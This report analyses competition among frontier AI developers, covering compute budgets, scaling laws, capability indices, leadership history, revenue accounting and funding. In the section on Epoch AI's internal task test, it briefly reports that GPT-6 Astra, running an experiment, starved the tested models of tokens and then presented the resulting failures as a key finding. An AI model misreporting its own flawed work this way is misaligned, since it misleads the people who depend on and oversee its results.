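# Competition among frontier AI developers and the question of who leads

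## The companies at the frontier and what they need to build a model

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Five American organisations have the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Several Chinese developers are some months behind. All of them compete for customers, chips, staff and money, and investors and governments want to know which of them leads and what could keep it ahead. The answer depends partly on how models are built, since some stages need far more computing power than others and some depend more on knowing what to try.

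### From raw text to a working product

Work on a language model begins with pretraining. The developer feeds a vast amount of text and computer code to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers measure this ability by the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token in a test text. A lower loss is better. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) by Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, the model is given "I really like" and the next token is "chocolate". A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it one tenth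 scores 2.30. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

A pretrained network can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts large numbers of tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Ben Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the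 difference to reinforcement learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), similarly interprets OpenAI's loss figures as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, and that pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3.

The final training run, which produces the model a developer releases, takes a minority of the developer's research compute budget. Before it, the developer tries out ideas at several sizes, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. It puts the share at 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for another, MiniMax, though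 MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without its video models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The figures cover only three companies, but the pattern has a straightforward cause. A method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, points out that testing whether a method scales often takes a lot of compute.

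Running the finished model is called inference, and every answer to a customer uses chip time that researchers could otherwise have had. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that research and development took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, while serving customers took less than a third. The two uses overlap, though. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before anything can grade them.

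### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Developers state the compute behind a model as a total number of FLOP and the speed of a chip as FLOP per second. The reference chip is Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that saves time and power.

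Companies use several makes of chip, so Epoch AI converts each fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Because the measure uses theoretical peak speed, two fleets of equal size in H100e can do quite different amounts of work.

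Data centre operators tend to measure a site by the electrical power it can draw, in gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the demand of roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Power is a loose guide to computing capacity, because newer chips do more with each watt. By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, a gigawatt of H100 servers provides about 690,000 H100e, while a gigawatt of Nvidia's later GB200 servers provides about 1.2 million. A whole building, including its cooling, can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the computing equipment alone, so a company's figure also depends on which of the two it counts.

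Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). To convert FLOP into cost, Denain and Wu assume that a chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second with the more precise 16-bit numbers, that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of that peak, and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 per hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 47 days. Denain and Wu chose their assumptions for Chinese firms, and Anthropic's chips and prices differ. But even if the cost were two or three times higher, a single run would be a small part of a half-year compute bill of $8.9 billion.

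### What a scaling law states

Developers keep buying chips because language models improve predictably with more compute. In a 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported training language models of many sizes and finding that loss on unseen text falls as a power law in compute, data and number of parameters. This means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. The programming podcast CoRecursive uses this result to explain why adding more chips worked so well.

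Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, and that it starts at 1.00. Ten times the compute brings it down to 0.89, a hundred times to 0.79, and a thousand times to 0.71. The third tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.09, compared with 0.11 for the first, and takes a hundred times as much additional compute. Halving the loss would take about a million times the original compute.

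The law predicts loss, but no formula predicts a model's abilities from its loss. When OpenAI released its figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. The law also describes only what happens when the method and the quality of the data stay the same and the quantities grow. With better data or a better method, a developer can reach a lower loss on the same compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's data on 13 models that the company's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

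### The main developers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its strongest released model is GPT-6.2 Astra. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the company since a reorganisation in 2025, and Microsoft holds a large stake. OpenAI rents its compute, most of it Nvidia chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI hardware. Its income comes from ChatGPT subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models in their own software.

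Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, sells the Claude models, mainly to businesses and programmers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell them through their clouds. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. In October 2026 it filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the seven co-founders share 50.1% of the general vote, while a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The company runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and its own software assigns jobs among them. Claude Fable 5.2 is its strongest released model.

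Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and builds the Gemini models. It uses Google's own fleet of chips, including the TPUs that Google designs. Gemini earns money through subscriptions and Google's cloud business, but the laboratory does not depend on that revenue because Google can also fund it from search advertising profits.

Meta Superintelligence Labs makes the Muse models. It belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which funds it with advertising revenue. Meta owns a very large number of chips and has also rented computing capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave since late 2025.

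xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok models and merged into SpaceX in 2026; Epoch AI lists it as SpaceXAI. Most of its chips stand in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, named Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It sells access to Grok, and SpaceX now also rents computing capacity to outside customers, Anthropic and Google among them.

The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists how China's six leading firms earn money: consumer apps, paid access to models, projects for companies and government, licence fees, and indirect gains in cloud and advertising. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so outsiders know what they spend on research. In Europe the main contender is Mistral, a Paris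 company that also publishes open-weight models. Amazon supplies Anthropic with chips and also trains its own models. Nobody outside Amazon knows much about the scale of that effort, which may have plenty of compute.

### Renting compute or belonging to a company that owns it

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the hardware they use. They contract for compute instead, often with companies that also sell rival models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first and learn about its business from its orders. All three are also investors in Anthropic and customers of it. To depend less on them, Anthropic has begun to lease data centres that outside partners will build and manage.

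By contrast, a laboratory inside a large technology company has access to plenty of chips but must share them with the company's other businesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Around half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Gemini. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next. Meta's recommenders, which pick the posts and advertisements on Instagram, used about half of its AI compute in mid-2025, according to third-party estimates. That share has probably shrunk since Meta began to focus heavily on frontier models later that year.

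The number of chips Google or Meta has is a poor guide to what its frontier researchers can use, and any estimate for the two laboratories depends on how one separates frontier AI from everything else. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no clean definition. xAI fits neither pattern well. It has large data centres within its own corporate group, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

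### The factors in dispute

Explanations of who leads, or who will, cite fairly few causes. One is capital, since a developer must commit to chips and buildings years before the models that run on them earn anything. Another is compute. Forlini quotes Anthropic telling investors that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". A third is limits to scaling, because chips, electricity and training data may run short, and some developers may be affected more than others. Epoch AI expects that the top developers could take up most of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their stocks of chips could grow only about as fast as the world's chip production.

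Other explanations emphasize people and ideas. Know-how includes the methods and data that let one company get more out of the same chips. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's algorithms as an example of how a developer with less compute might try to compete with a richer one through better ideas. Researchers hold much of this knowledge, so companies work hard to recruit them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered some researchers enormous pay packages and, according to Epoch AI, hand-delivered soup to them.

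The last factor is AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to build better ones. Anthropic states in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that this has begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that automating AI research is the core of its business plan and that it expects to lose to its rivals without this automation.

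## What it means for a developer to lead

People who argue about whether money, chips or ideas will decide the AI race often don't define "lead". A developer can lead by selling the best model, by having an unreleased model that is better than any on sale, by improving faster than its rivals from a low starting point, or by running the largest business. A different company may lead in each of these ways at the same time.

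Most rankings compare released models because outsiders can test them. On that basis, Anthropic took the lead on 9 November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders know far less about unreleased models, though a published result sometimes reveals that a strong one exists. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, Linford (2026) reported that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day.

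How fast a developer is improving is separate from how far ahead or behind it is. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, Meta's best model scored 133 in April 2025 and 152.6 a year later. Meta gained almost 20 points while the best score from any company rose by 14, but it was still six points behind. Similarly, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was estimating speed rather than the size of a lead when it reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace.

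Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, as Linford reported in *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (2026). That price reflects the future profits investors expect, which do not depend only on having the best model. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that, for most everyday purposes, Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic already sold.

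### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers advertise their scores on individual benchmarks (sets of tasks with a marking scheme). Models now quickly reach near-perfect scores on these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. None of these tests can show that a later model is much better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

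Epoch AI gets around this by joining many benchmarks, old and new, into one scale. It starts with a large table of models and benchmarks, which has many gaps because nobody has run every model on every test. Each score has to lie between 0 and 1. One number, C, stands for each model's capability. Two numbers describe each benchmark: its difficulty, D, and its slope, a, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score then follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

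expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores in the table. When some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare models tested on only one of the two.

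Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Those anchors are arbitrary and the scale has no maximum, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

Hard benchmarks matter most when comparing the leading models, as an example with invented numbers shows. On a benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model rated 169 should get 98% and a model rated 174 should get 99%. A few badly worded questions could hide that difference. On a benchmark with the same slope but difficulty 170, the two models should get 45% and 69%.

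When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes about half the time. The relationship may have changed since.

Epoch AI recalculates every model's ECI score as new results come in, so a score can change long after the model's release. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October 2026, the scores had risen to 169 and 166, according to Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The rise probably came from new benchmark data rather than changes to the models. It is therefore best to compare ECI scores from the same date.

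### How the Artificial Analysis index differs

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, takes a simpler approach. Its Intelligence Index is an average of test scores, weighted as the company chooses. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Four tests count for 15% each. In one, the model works through simulated office projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of files. In another, it makes changes to open-source software. In the third, it does scientific tasks at a command line, and in the fourth, it answers factual questions and is penalised for inventing answers.

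Artificial Analysis gives all models the same tests under the same conditions, which is an advantage over a table with many missing results. But the ranking depends heavily on which tests the company chose to include. Some of the marking also relies on AI judges. For the office projects, the company draws its judges from panels of one Anthropic, one OpenAI and one Google model, to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family.

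The index also changes too often to compare models over long periods. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tasks in which a model acts over many steps. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with a score of 63. It then adopted a newer edition of one test and replaced another with a workflow test whose questions are private. When version 5 of the index came out in October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 59, as Linford reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (2026). Carbon's lower score does not mean it was worse than Opus 5, because the two scores came from different sets of tests.

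Neither index gives much weight to the time and money a model needs to reach its score. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5, but it needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to O'Shei (2026) in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. The model wrote 275 million tokens over the nine tests, almost four times as many as the median competitor. A company that needs quick answers might rank the models quite differently.

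### Turning a score gap into months

A gap in points means little to most people, so analysts often convert it to time by dividing it by the rate at which the best score has been rising. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before that.

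Fable 5.2 scored 174 at release, beating the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the best score rises by 14 points a year, that 5-point lead equals 4.3 months of progress, and at 15 points a year it equals 4.0 months. At the pace of 2023, the same lead would have equaled seven months or more.

The uncertainty in the scores matters much more than the choice between 14 and 15. The leading models of summer 2026 had 90% ranges of about three points either way. If Fable 5.2 and Astra have similar ranges, and if their errors are independent, the true gap could be from about 1 point to 9, or from under a month to almost eight months. The real range is probably narrower, because scores from the same tests share some errors, and subtracting one score from the other cancels them.

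Converting a lead into months gives the time the frontier as a whole normally takes to cover that distance. It does not predict how long the runner-up will take, because the runner-up may have its next model almost ready. Fable 5.2's "four-month" lead lasted about a week, because by 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with it on ECI.

The same arithmetic shows how far behind each developer was in the past. The table shows how many points behind the best model from any developer each American developer's best released model was, and converts that gap to months at 14 points a year. The scores are Epoch AI's as of 1 September 2026.

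| Developer | End of August 2025 | End of February 2026 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | in front | in front | 0.8 (1 month) |
| Anthropic | 5.6 (5 months) | 1.2 (1 month) | in front |
| Google DeepMind | 4.2 (4 months) | 1.6 (1 month) | 5.4 (5 months) |
| xAI | 3.1 (3 months) | 4.1 (4 months) | 6.3 (5 months) |
| Meta | 17.0 (15 months) | 23.2 (20 months) | 7.3 (6 months) |

Meta's gap grew between the first two dates because Epoch AI's data include no new Meta model in the twelve months before Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta's researchers may have made good progress during that time, but a ranking of released models could not reflect it. Google's position changed nearly as abruptly. In August it was about five months behind, and in October, as Mantell and Stewart reported, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 and brought Google within three points of the top, its closest since February.

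By November the best score was above its earlier trend. A line through the record scores up to June 2026 gives about 168 for the week Fable 5.2 appeared. Fable 5.2 scored 174, six points higher, which the line would not have reached until about five months later. Some of the gap may come from the refitting that also raised Astra's score, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point.

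### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

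Epoch AI's dated list of record-holders confirms these figures. It has 17 new leaders, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, which took the lead on 9 June 2026, and the median completed stay at the top was 48 days. But "changed hands" is misleading, because in 8 of the 17 cases OpenAI replaced one of its own models. An OpenAI model led on all but 39 days of the 21 months between September 2024 and June 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led on 16 of those days and its Gemini 3 Pro on the other 23.

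The same data support two interpretations, that competition was frantic and that one company was nearly always ahead. Both are uncertain because the median new leader beat the old one by only about two points, which is less than the usual error. For example, Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro with a score of 162.5 (90% range 159 to 166) against 161.7 (159 to 165).

Such a ranking still has some value when the ranges overlap, but it should give the probability that one model is more capable than another instead of a verdict. Epoch AI began calculating these probabilities in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169, yet Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable of the two. They give it a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower. A three-point lead can therefore be fairly reliable, but many of the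 changes on the list had margins of a point or less and could have gone the other way with slightly different tests.

Even a correct list might reflect release dates more than ability. Suppose two equally capable developers each improve by 14 points a year and release a model every three months, with their release dates six weeks apart. Each new model will beat the developer's own last one by 3.5 points and the rival's by 1.75, so the lead will change every six weeks even though neither developer is ever more capable than the other. These invented figures are close to the real ones, which are a median of seven weeks in the lead and a median margin of two points.

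The Decoder takes models' short stays at the top as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. When one OpenAI model replaces another, a short stay is weak evidence of this, because any developer can shorten its models' time at the top by releasing more often. Changes between companies are more informative. If one of the two imaginary developers had been six months ahead, the other would never have reached the top, because the leader would always have released something better first. So if a leader releases its models promptly, a rival that overtakes it is probably behind by less than the time since the leader's last release. Google overtook OpenAI in November 2025, six weeks after GPT-5 Pro came out. OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later, too soon for it to have started on the new model in response.

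On this evidence, Google and Anthropic have at times been within a couple of months of OpenAI, which was still usually ahead until mid-2026. Nothing in the record suggests another year-long lead like GPT-4's.

### The standings in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable was first, Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

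A different model, Astra, came first on a newer benchmark described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built its 206 tasks with 14 specialist data suppliers. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be worth the most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. They also thought Astra was bad at software engineering, Fable was smart but expensive, and Neon was an impressive improvement for Google but overrated.

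The largest disagreement comes from a test that Epoch AI built from its own staff's work. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would have, and attempted each task once without help. Epoch AI marked the results against the standard it sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65%.

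A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on the marking scheme, which is still a fail. Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over only at 100%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a chart in the house style, Fable 5.1 produced one so crowded that it failed to communicate.

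In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two that were about equal on Epoch AI's index were far apart on the paper's tasks.

Chance could account for some of the 17-point difference. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a model that scored 100% instead of 40% on a single task would raise its average by more than five points. But the full difference would require gaps on several tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

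A better explanation is that a single number hides differences in what models are good at. Lee also calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Kan and colleagues found the same weakness in the later Astra using quite different tasks. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier looked for patterns in benchmark scores. The strongest was general capability, and the next strongest was a profile so typical of Anthropic's models that they called it "Claudiness". An index that reduces all scores to general capability may well underrate a developer whose models excel in that second profile.

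Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark, so they tend to leave out open-ended work that calls for judgement. The models did worst on such work in Epoch AI's October round, and Fable 5.2 may have improved more at it. Still, Epoch AI's marking scheme reflects the preferences of one research organisation, and Astra came first on GDPx, which also consists of professional tasks. That is a good reason not to treat Epoch AI's result as the true ranking. A company would do better to test the models on its own work.

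Developers can also train for the tests. Epoch AI says its index will overestimate a model if the developer has optimised it for certain benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Scores that developers report themselves may be cherry-picked, so Epoch AI adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards. According to Linford, Artificial Analysis has moved 60% of its tests out of public view. Hiding the questions prevents developers from training on the answers, but it does less to stop them from training on similar tasks, which can raise a score without making the model more useful elsewhere.

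### Strong models that few people can use

All of these rankings omit models that outsiders cannot test, and some include models that most people cannot use. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index at the end of October, when only selected users had access to it. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans but reserves Mythos 5.2, its twin without the guardrails, for vetted groups, as Linford reported in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026).

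These restrictions could change the history of who led. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner companies were already using it to fix bugs. It scored 165 on a cybersecurity-only version of ECI, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that month, scored 162. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI's list of general record-holders omits Mythos Preview and shows OpenAI staying in front until June, but Anthropic may have had the more capable model for part of the spring.

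Anyone predicting who will have the best model next year needs to consider unreleased models, even though a customer comparing products can ignore them. A developer can use an unreleased model in its own research as soon as the model is good enough to help.

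## Capital: who can pay for the next models

A developer can pay for chips and data centres with money from customers, from investors who buy its shares, from lenders, or from a parent company that profits from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, so they rely on the other three.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs can pay for new models more easily because their parent companies earn large advertising profits. In 2025, the operations of Alphabet, Google's parent company, generated about $165 billion in cash, and Alphabet spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment. Meta's operations generated about $116 billion, and it spent about $72 billion. That income also helps smaller companies borrow. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius, which rents out AI chips, said in a sponsored article on The Information that Meta had promised to take any chips Nebius could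 not sell to others, which let Nebius borrow on Meta's credit.

xAI can draw on SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026 and was worth around $2 trillion by October. That month SpaceX announced its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*, attributes to its AI business. One customer of that business is Anthropic, which agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic is therefore helping to pay for a competitor's models.

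### Why revenue figures are hard to compare

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That was 47% more than in the second quarter and twelve times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic had first overtaken OpenAI one quarter earlier.

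OpenAI and Anthropic have different kinds of customers. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers and businesses each provide about half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Anthropic depends more on large accounts. It has more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year, including about 250 that spent over $10 million, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Two customers accounted for around a fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

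Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales differently. Both sell some of their services through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only its own share. If the cut were $20, OpenAI would record $80, although both companies would earn the same profit. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the relationship with the customer.

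The difference is large enough to have misled the press. In September 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI's run-rate revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was $70 billion. That figure had been adjusted for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. By OpenAI's usual method it was $50 billion. If the same 40% adjustment applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue for the quarter would rise from $10 billion to $14 billion, and it would trail Anthropic by about 17% instead of 41%.

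Another weakness of run rates is that companies choose what to extrapolate. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $40 billion, yet its run rate at the end of that quarter was $50 billion. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that OpenAI adds the revenue from its active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Because the run rate is partly a forecast, quarterly revenue is a safer basis for comparison, once one allows for the partner sales.

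### Losses on paper and losses in cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly five times its revenue. But its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used over the same six months (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). After spending $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, it had about $3.45 billion left.

Almost all of the loss came from convertible notes, loans that can be converted into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares currently worth $1 billion. If the share price rises fivefold, the company owes the investor shares worth $5 billion, and its accounts show a loss of $4 billion. No cash leaves the company, and the loss is large because investors think the company has become more valuable. Mowshowitz adds that the holders of Anthropic's notes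 had in effect already converted them.

The operating result, which leaves out such revaluations, is more useful for judging the business. Companies also publish an adjusted version that excludes the cost of paying staff in shares. Anthropic's adjusted figure excludes charges for matching its employees' charitable donations as well.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
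| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Operating result | $0.6 billion loss | $13.5 billion loss |
| Net result | $23.3 billion loss | not public |

OpenAI's business consumes cash, but the losses in the table don't measure how much. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) warns against treating an operating loss as a cash outflow. For example, a company that pays for computing capacity in advance loses the cash now and records the expense later. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned, and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last just under three years at the current rate, enough for several more models, but the rate has been rising.

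### What investors have put in

By late October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count. It then went public. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64 billion. Demand was strong enough that it sold more shares than proposed, at $83 each, and raised $81 billion.

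In the November proposal, nearly all of the shares were to be sold by Anthropic itself rather than by existing holders. If that also held for the final sale, the company has roughly $210 billion, less whatever it has spent since. It gave up only about 5% of its shares to raise the new money, because investors valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion. A high share price lets a developer fund compute by selling a smaller stake. By 4 December the price had risen to 45% above the offer price, so any further shares sold then would have raised more money per share.

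OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. In November it was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had raised the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By early December it had lowered both the valuation and the amount it wanted, and was still struggling to complete the $20 billion round. It has put off its stock market listing until 2027.

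### Compute commitments

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent computing capacity over several years, not existing debt or past spending. Some commitments are much firmer than others. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX would cost about $45 billion if it ran its full term, until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any one time. By contrast, its cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

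Published totals of Anthropic's spending commitments rose fivefold in two months. On 6 September 2026, *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put the commitments in the company's announcements at more than $180 billion. On 29 September, Almazora (2026) reported $518 billion from a draft of the prospectus. By 21 October, a later draft showed more than $600 billion, plus up to $150 billion still under negotiation. The public filing of 26 October left the total blank. Tully added up seven contracts in it to get $630 billion, of which 70% was non-cancellable, while Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The amended filing of 2 November gave an official figure of $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after 30 September.

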